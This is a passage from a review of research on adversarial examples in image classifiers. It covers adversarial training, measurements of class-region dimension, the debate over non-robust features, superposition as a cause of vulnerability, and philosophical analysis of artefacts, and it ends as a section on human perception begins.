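The most widely used defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the procedure first searches for the change within the budget that most increases the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels. In symbols, it replaces the ordinary loss L(x, t), for an image x of class t, with

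max L(x + δ, t), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner search makes training slow because every step of every attack requires another pass through the network. One-step attacks take less computation, but they work only where the network is close to linear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, networks trained on one-step attacks resisted strong attacks on 22.7% of test images, and networks trained on ten-step attacks did so on 23.8%. At 32/255, the figures were 0% and 4.1%.

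These percentages estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they know and count the images the network still gets right. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find changes that the known ones missed.

Some defences worked by accidentally hiding the gradients that attackers follow, but changes to an image as small as before could still produce a wrong label. According to *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), new attacks quickly broke many defences whose inventors had tested them incompletely. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on it.

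*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust network on each of three datasets. Its last column gives the average drop in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, across the robust networks whose exact architecture also has a published result without adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Highest robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network | Average loss |
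|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

An ordinary network typically has a robust accuracy of 0% at these budgets, so adversarial training helps a great deal. But attacks still change the best CIFAR-10 network's label from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 test pictures. Robust networks are also usually less accurate on ordinary photographs. Bunzel found only two that beat the ordinary baseline for their architecture or a closely related one, both by less than half a percentage point.

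The records are less certain than their precise figures make them seem. All three belong to Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in an already trained network's features. Its inventors designed an attack that reduced its advantage without removing it, but they tested the attack on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record holders. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. The newest network on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so the figures for 2026 may partly reflect a lack of recent entries.

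### Measuring a class region

Robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour only close to real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues asked how large the whole class region is. They used the stricter definition, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, and called the region the network's *perceptual manifold* for that class. Most of it is far from any photograph, so they needed a way to sample it. They started from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then changed the values slightly in the direction that most increased the log-probability of, say, "cat", and reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They repeated these steps until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 0.9. They collected up to a million such images and asked how many dimensions the collection had.

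In the strict mathematical sense, the region has all D dimensions, because from almost any image in it, one can change any pixel value very slightly and stay inside. A more useful measure is the number of directions in which the images vary substantially, which the researchers measured in two ways.

One is the participation ratio. Standard statistics can break down the variation in a set of images into D independent directions, with variances λ₁ to λ_D. The participation ratio is

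(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Three directions with variances 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method uses distances instead. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples fill a d-dimensional space, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first about 83% of the time in two dimensions, but about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions. The method finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, so it gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional regions.

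For comparison, the researchers applied both measures to real photographs of each class. The table's first row is for a WideResNet that labelled 94.8% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and had 0% robust accuracy.

| Network | Dimensions of image space | Class region, participation ratio | Photographs, participation ratio | Class region, nearest neighbours | Photographs, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
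| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension had just two distinguishable values, 20 dimensions would allow about a million images, and 3,060 dimensions would allow a 922-digit number of images. The samples look like coloured static to people.

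CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the researchers defined its region for a sentence as every image whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the sentence's vector. The region for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had practically the same dimension as those for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". The meaning of the words therefore has little to do with why CLIP's regions are so large, and training on captions has not removed the cause.

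However, the threshold of 0.6 is strangely high, because photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 against a sentence such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The measured region therefore leaves out ordinary photographs and contains images that score twice as high. The result shows how easily an optimiser can raise CLIP's similarity score, but it is weaker evidence about which pictures CLIP would call a cat when choosing among several labels.

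### From large regions to adversarial examples

The proposed link to adversarial examples is that if a region extends in nearly every direction, any picture is likely to be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for an idealised region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

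(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid.

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the image's value and the ellipsoid's centre has a variance of 1/6 in each of these D − d directions. The second term covers the other d directions, in which a random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre. Only the part of that distance beyond the radius contributes to the term.

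For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509. Two random images are on average 512 apart, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than another random point. The researchers put the figure for an ellipsoid with the full number of dimensions at about 50. (The formula gives only about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

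An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much farther away than that. The model supports the general idea that regions of higher dimension are closer, but doesn't by itself predict that such small attacks will succeed.

More direct evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, although none was trained with dimension in mind. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

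The samples also changed. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and every sample still looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimension were deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140), and some of their samples were recognisable animals. This is probably the paper's most striking result, because the search started from noise and used no photographs.

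Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires regions of about the dimension of human concepts. A correlation across 18 networks can't establish that, because adversarial training might shrink the regions and separately protect photographs against attack. To test this, researchers would need to shrink the regions by some other method and then attack the networks. Low dimension also doesn't guarantee that a network's categories resemble people's. An appendix compares the directions in which a region's samples vary most with those in which photographs vary most. Even for the most robust networks, the two sets matched barely better than random directions would.

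### Photographs as a stand-in for human categories

The comparison with people uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs to represent everything a person would call a cat. But people also recognise cats in line drawings, silhouettes, cartoons and photographs with faint noise. They would still recognise a cat after a slight change to almost any single pixel, so strictly the human region has all 3,072 dimensions too. The appendices do not address this.

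How much it matters depends on the measure. Suppose that photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10, and that someone adds random noise to them with a total variance s times that of the photographs. The new ratio is

(1 + s)² / (1/10 + (2s + s²)/3,072).

Noise with 5% of the photographs' variance raises the ratio from 10 to about 11, and noise with as much variance as the photographs raises it only to about 40. Noisy cat images therefore can't account for a figure of 3,060. The nearest-neighbour estimate is much more sensitive to noise. If the collection contained many noisy copies of each photograph, an image's nearest neighbours would be other copies of the same photograph, all at almost the same distance, and the estimate would rise from about 20 to the hundreds or higher.

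Nobody has measured how much drawings, silhouettes and other such images would raise the human figure. It would have to rise about 300-fold to match an ordinary network, which seems implausible. A 25-fold rise would match the most robust networks' average of about 250 dimensions, and an eightfold rise would match the "deer" region, which has 80. So the evidence that ordinary networks have far larger regions than people is fairly strong, but the claim that the most robust networks are still exponentially misaligned depends much more on how narrowly the photographs sample the human category.

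### Starting from noise

The sampling method raises a different problem, because the ordinary WideResNet's samples are evidently still almost entirely the noise they started from, with a slight change that made the network confident. Images of pure noise vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is close to the maximum. A million of them would have a ratio of about 3,063 with no network involved, and the WideResNet's samples have a ratio of about 3,060.

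The finding still shows that practically any random image is very close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat. But the participation ratio mostly reflects how short that distance was. Samples that barely moved keep the dimension of the initial noise, so some of the correlation between high dimension and short distance comes from the method itself. An unbiased sample of the region might give a different figure.

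Salvatore and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they repeated the search for the "truck" region starting from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, but networks with long distances from noise also had long distances from photographs. This supports using noise to measure distance, but they did not report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs. In another appendix, they acknowledge that the samples have more contrast than real photographs, partly because the search pushes pixel values to their extremes.

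*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper involving two of the same researchers, gives a better answer. Its method relies on how flat spaces intersect. In three dimensions, a plane and a line nearly always meet, while two lines nearly always miss. In general, flat spaces of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space usually meet if a + b is at least D. To estimate the dimension of a network's "cat" region, the researchers took a training image of another class, chose a random flat slice of image space through it, and searched only within that slice for an image that the network would label "cat" with a probability of at least one half. If the search starts to succeed when slices have d dimensions, the region has an effective dimension of about D − d.

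For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the region for every class had more than 3,000 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Changing the source of the starting images had no effect. The dimension count is a different quantity from the participation ratio, but it makes it unlikely that the noise alone produced the large figure.

The 2022 results also complicate the proposed explanation because larger class regions, as measured by dimension, were associated with better learning. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and ordinary corruptions of the test images. Dimension also rose with the width of the network and the number of training images. It was lower in networks that had memorised random labels and so had learned nothing they could apply to new images.

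The two papers may not contradict each other, since most of the networks in the 2026 comparison had adversarial training, while the 2022 comparison mainly varied size, data and training settings. More useful training might spread each class more widely through image space, and adversarial training might then reduce that spread. But Fort and colleagues' evidence contradicts a general rule that lower dimension makes a network more reliable.

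### Images that only a network can label

If class regions extend far beyond photographs, it should be easy to find images that a network labels confidently but people cannot label. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made such images in 2014, which became known as fooling images. One of their methods, evolutionary search, makes random variations of an image, keeps those that score highest for a chosen class, and repeats. Some searches varied the pixels directly and produced static, while others varied a small program that draws patterns and produced images closer to abstract art. Networks trained on ImageNet assigned familiar labels to both kinds with at least 99.6% confidence.

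*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* concludes that human and network categories have completely different contours, since changes that people can't see alter a network's label while enormous changes may leave it the same. The notes sensibly caution that nobody had run the same search on people, and that any classifier that works with very many features might have the same weakness. The networks also had no "none of these" class, so they had to choose some label, but this hardly explains their 99.6% confidence.

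Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a real photograph and reverses the usual attack. The altered image x′ must be *at least* a certain distance from the original x, and the network must still give x′ the correct label. The method repeatedly changes the image to lower the loss for the correct label, and pushes it back out whenever it comes closer to x than the minimum distance.

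On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified every such image correctly, with a confidence of nearly 1, up to a distance of 16. At that distance, the changes were about as large as the picture's own content, and the objects looked like coloured noise. An independently trained network, VGG-11, classified only 48.5% of these images correctly. On ImageNet photographs, a second network classified about one in ten correctly at a moderate distance and none at the largest, so the evidence that remains in the images is mostly specific to the network used in the search.

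The human evidence is thin, because it comes from a pilot in which five people made 260 judgements. Unlike the network, they could answer "cannot tell". They were right on 85% of the unaltered images, 63% of those at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. They did about as badly on photographs with random noise of the same size, with 50% right at a distance of 5, 44% at 8 and 5% at 16. The pilot therefore shows that people stop recognizing the object while the network's label stays the same, but it does not show that these changes confuse people more than noise does.

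The limited noise results help with the question of noisy cats. At a distance of 12, where the noise was still weaker than the picture's content, people classified the images correctly only 8% of the time. In images this small, the human region apparently can't extend very far into noisy images.

Adversarial training did not help against the reversed attack. A network that withstood 45% of ordinary attacks still kept its label on all of Borji's images at the largest distance. Adversarial training penalises a wrong label only near a photograph, so it does not stop the right label from extending into noise, and within the budget it rewards the network for extending it.

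The result also fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that their network with 43% robust accuracy still had class regions of more than a thousand dimensions. The networks whose samples included recognisable deer and horses would be a harder test, but Borji tested none of them.

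## Features that predict the label but that people do not use

A tiny change that looks like noise to people can make a network label a panda "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that such changes carry real information about the new class. On this account, photographs contain patterns that people don't notice and that a tiny change can reverse, and networks learn these patterns because they predict the label well. Most researchers had previously treated the changes as noise, an accident of fitting a flexible function to limited data in a space of many dimensions.

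### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are only two classes, "dog" and "frog", with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, so "how furry is this picture?" counts if someone can write it as a calculation. Each feature is on a scale where its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

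E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the training distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the correct label. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the minimum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make to that image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above 0, but an attacker can make the average in the second one negative. The feature then points to the wrong class more than to the right one.

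For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst change of at most ε per pixel lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, the same quantity as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.5, but ε‖w‖₁ is 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The worst change lowers the first feature's usefulness to 0.4 and the second's to −0.3. Nothing in ordinary training favors the first feature, because both are equally useful on unaltered images.

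### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They then chose a new class for each training image and altered the image to make the network assign it that class. They limited the total change to a length of 0.5, which is typically about two steps out of 255 for each pixel value. Each altered image was labelled with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

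In one version they picked the new classes at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". They also ran both versions on a restricted ImageNet set, which groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
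|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in that set are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, although the false labels would not have trained the new network to do that.

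The version with fixed labels is more informative. Every training picture labelled "frog" looks like a dog, so a network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs "frog" and get nearly everything wrong. The new network instead labelled 43.7% of the photographs correctly, and its answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, a network trained on the altered pictures gave the correct label for 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. The adversarially trained network's classifications are hard to change within the budget, so the alterations made with it added little that could predict the new class.

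The experiment also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images with fixed labels. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if networks pick up similar non-robust features from similar data.

A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. It used a robust network, trained on adversarial examples, whose second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x). For each training image x, the researchers took an unrelated training image and altered it to produce an image xᵣ that made ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖ as small as possible. They gave xᵣ the label of x. The robust network responded similarly to xᵣ and x, but the features it ignored came mostly from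 the unrelated image and so did not help predict the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test images | Attacks up to length 0.25 | Attacks up to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
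| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, because fragility also depends on the training data. But at the larger budget, training on the "robust" images gave less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training did, and making those images required a network that was already robust.

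### Replies from other researchers

The relabelling result shows that some adversarial changes contain patterns that predict the label on new photographs, but not that all of them do. The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, some of which tested other explanations for the result.

The alterations may have contained faint traces of features that people do use. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, so features that people use had leaked into that training set. Goh compares this with 88%, which seems to be the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so the leak could explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. With fixed labels, the linear classifier scored 6.8%,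 worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

Another reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), produced adversarial examples without any useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18s and searched for changes that would fool one target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. With changes limited to 8/255, they fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% also fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new kind of adversarial example, the resulting network learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for dogs, scoring 75.9% on them and only 2.5% on the correct ones.

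Nakkiran's rerun with the standard attack also gave a weaker result than the original. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the new network scored 23.7% on correct labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so it relied more on visible content than on the alterations. When the limit was on the alteration's overall length, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. The architecture and the limits on the alterations differed from the original's, and how much a network relies on non-robust features apparently depends on such details.

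Nakkiran constructed an example in which a network becomes fragile even though the data contain only a robust feature. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker moves every pixel almost halfway towards the other colour. A ResNet-18 was also robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of about 0.5% of the range from black to white was enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

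Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted most of this. They wrote that their claim was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their explanation of why other adversarial examples transfer.

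Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels then classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace explains this as distillation, meaning that the first network's labels carry information about what it has learned, even when they are wrong.

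This explains well where the information comes from, since the first network in the original experiment had also learned from correct labels. It is less successful at explaining away the version with fixed labels. There, the rule "next class on the list" set the labels in advance and the first network contributed only the alterations, so they must have carried the information.

Nakkiran also calls the definition of useful, non-robust features vacuous. Any robust feature can be modified to respond strongly to a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. The modified feature agrees with the original on every photograph, but an attacker can reverse it by adding the pattern. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust under the formal definition, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap but reply that their experiment rules out such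 features as the explanation, because an attack on one would add only the useless pattern, and a network trained on that pattern would learn nothing about real photographs.

A later critique, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), tested whether the features are useful for anything except labelling. It compared supervised training with three other kinds, including one in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image, and took each feature set's worst score across the four. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On the original team's measure, which covers only labelling, the scores were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. As *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out, this doesn't contradict the claim that non-robust features help a classifier. But it suggests that their value depends largely on the task being labelling, and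 that they would be less useful to a network with other tasks to learn.

### Two features in one dimension

The features account describes patterns in the data but does not explain how a network stores them. A second explanation of adversarial examples is based on superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

Suppose a layer has room for a single number, h, and the network needs to record both whiskers and headlights. It can store whiskers as positive values and headlights as negative ones:

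h = (whiskers) − (headlights).

Later layers take the strength of whiskers to be h when h is positive, and the strength of headlights to be −h when h is negative. A cat with a whisker strength of 0.8 gives h = 0.8, so the network detects whiskers at 0.8 and headlights at 0. Cars work the same way, with h negative. The method fails only when both features occur together. If whiskers and headlights are both at 0.8, then h = 0 and the network detects neither. Few photographs contain both, so the network can represent two features with one number and rarely make a mistake.

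An attacker can create the rare combination on purpose. With only one partner for whiskers, this takes as much headlight as there is whisker. Larger layers make it easier, because each feature can overlap slightly with many others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the general formula. If feature i has strength aᵢ and the layer stores it along the direction vᵢ, which has length 1, the reading for feature j is

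aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles. Suppose whiskers have an overlap of −0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an attacker raises each of those to just 0.08, the interference is 100 × 0.08 × (−0.1) = −0.8, and the whiskers are gone. Ordinary photographs activate few features at once, so they seldom produce sums like this.

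Real networks often have more to store than they have room for. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet calculates its thousand class scores from only 512 numbers.

### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended their experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Such a network stores more features when most of them are zero on most inputs. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on inputs with different proportions of zeros and attacked each with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs,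 as in the whiskers example. The dip may occur because each feature in such a pair has only one partner for an attacker to exploit.

Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, so in the toy networks, changing either robustness or the number of features per dimension changed the other. Varying the proportion of zeros also changes the test inputs, so the networks are not compared on the same inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make the measured effect too small.

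For real image classifiers, they compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training, but they could not directly change or measure superposition. As a stand-in, they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The error was smaller on the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but a robust network's activity may vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. In a separate test, strong attacks raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts.

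Gorton and Lewis claim less in their paper than its title suggests. They conclude that superposition is "at least one causal factor" and say the possibility that it is the primary cause is worth taking seriously. Stevinson and colleagues make a narrower claim, that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Linear classifiers support the claim that it is not necessary, since they have no hidden features that could be in superposition and are still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

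To show that superposition is sufficient, Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which each input contains separate evidence for several classes and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The true answer can therefore be recalculated after any attack. They controlled superposition by forcing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. For this linear network, the best way to push an input from class j to class k is to change each input value in proportion to

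vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores that value and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

The same formula holds for a linear network without superposition, so the close match is less surprising than it looks. Overlap does affect which inputs the attack changes. When directions overlap, the attack can influence the choice between j and k by changing the evidence for unrelated classes, which would have no effect if all the directions were at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs were correlated, which changes how networks arrange their features. As the arrangements of different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred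 between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also report the predicted structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image sets, mostly with a narrow layer added before the class scores.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the adversarial noise that makes a network label a dog "frog" contains a faint pattern that real frogs have. On the superposition account, the noise may instead contain small amounts of many unrelated features that happen to add up to "frog" inside the network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can still learn from such images because the unrelated features are useful, but they did not repeat the relabelling experiment to test this.

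*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tried to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 faint features stood for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

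The experiment's settings account for much of the result. When 80% of the values are zero, an attack a tenth as long as the average input is about twice as long as all the faint features in a typical input combined, so a network under such an attack gains almost nothing by storing them. The toy network also reconstructs its input and assigns no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "faint". Elimadi chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training, and acknowledges that the findings apply only to toy models. Elimadi also credits Gorton and Lewis with showing that adversarial examples arise from superposition, which is a stronger claim than Gorton and Lewis made. The proposed chain of causes is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in an image classifier.

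### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

A faint pattern that predicts "frog" on new photographs may still not be a fact about frogs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that participants in the debate have wrongly assumed that whatever isn't noise must be signal. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a by-product of the way someone records or processes data.

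A lens flare is a familiar example. It gives good information about where the light in a scene came from, but its shape and colour depend on the lens, and it would be a mistake to take it for an object in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Approximating a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of smooth waves produces an overshoot beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is excellent for locating the jump but misrepresents the signal's value there. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it wasn't part of the forest.

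Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, produced jointly by the photographs and the way the network processes them, though Buckner doesn't conclude that they are. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real markings in plumage that looks plain to people. So the fact that people can't see a feature doesn't show whether it is an artefact or a real property of the object.

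The riddle in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People expect emeralds to be green after t, and Goodman asked what justifies this expectation. The best answer he found was that "green" is entrenched in our habits of description. W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors.

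A network faces the same problem, because many rules fit its training images equally well. Buckner argues that Quine's answer justifies people's habits only by their success. If a network's features predict as well as ours or better, that standard gives no reason to prefer ours. In some sciences, such as predicting protein folding, progress might depend on features that nobody can understand. The analogy is imperfect, because "grue" gives wrong predictions after t if emeralds stay green, while non-robust features still predict the labels of new photographs from the same source.

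Buckner proposes several ways to detect artefacts. Researchers could trace which design choices in a network produce which features. They could also look for the same feature with very different methods, since an artefact of one method should not turn up in the others. Or they could intervene on the feature and see whether anything else in the world changes.

Existing experiments that compare methods have mixed results. Five architectures learned from images altered using one ResNet-50, so the patterns are not peculiar to one design. Networks trained on the altered images also scored 55% with random training labels and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. But the low scores outside supervised training suggest that the patterns depend partly on the task. And since the networks that agree all learned from CIFAR-10, the patterns could be an artefact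 of how people took, chose and shrank its photographs.

### What "fragile" means

The most fragile feature in a set can also be the one that predicts the label most reliably. Suppose a coarse feature averages +1 for dogs and −1 for frogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Its sign gives the right label about 84% of the time. A fine feature averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. If an attacker shifts either feature by 0.25 toward the wrong class, the coarse one is still right 77% of the time, while the fine one is almost never right.

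Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points. The attacker's shift is a quarter of a standard deviation for the coarse feature and five standard deviations for the fine one, but both shifts count equally towards the attack budget. In their model, vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance. Adversarial training reduces the vulnerability by making the classifier treat the fine feature as noisier than it is, which somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

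Whether a feature counts as fragile therefore depends on which changes are allowed, and people choose those changes. With a shift of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the fine feature would still be right 84% of the time and would count as robust. Researchers allow only small changes in pixel values because they want changes that people barely notice, so the definition of fragility depends partly on human vision.

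The formulas that define "non-robust" don't measure whether people can understand a feature, although Buckner takes the term to mean incomprehensible to people. A faint stripe that anyone could see if it were pointed out would be non-robust if a small enough change could erase it. A pattern could also survive every allowed attack and still mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a feature is fragile under attack and whether it is alien to human perception.

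## Whether people and robust networks draw the same boundaries

For years hardly anyone tested whether the changes that mislead networks also affect people. The answer seemed obvious because people still see a panda in the picture that a network labels "gibbon". But they would still say "panda" if the change made the animal look very slightly more like a gibbon to them. Detecting such a small effect requires harder viewing conditions or a different question, and experimenters have tried both.

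### Glimpses of attacked photographs

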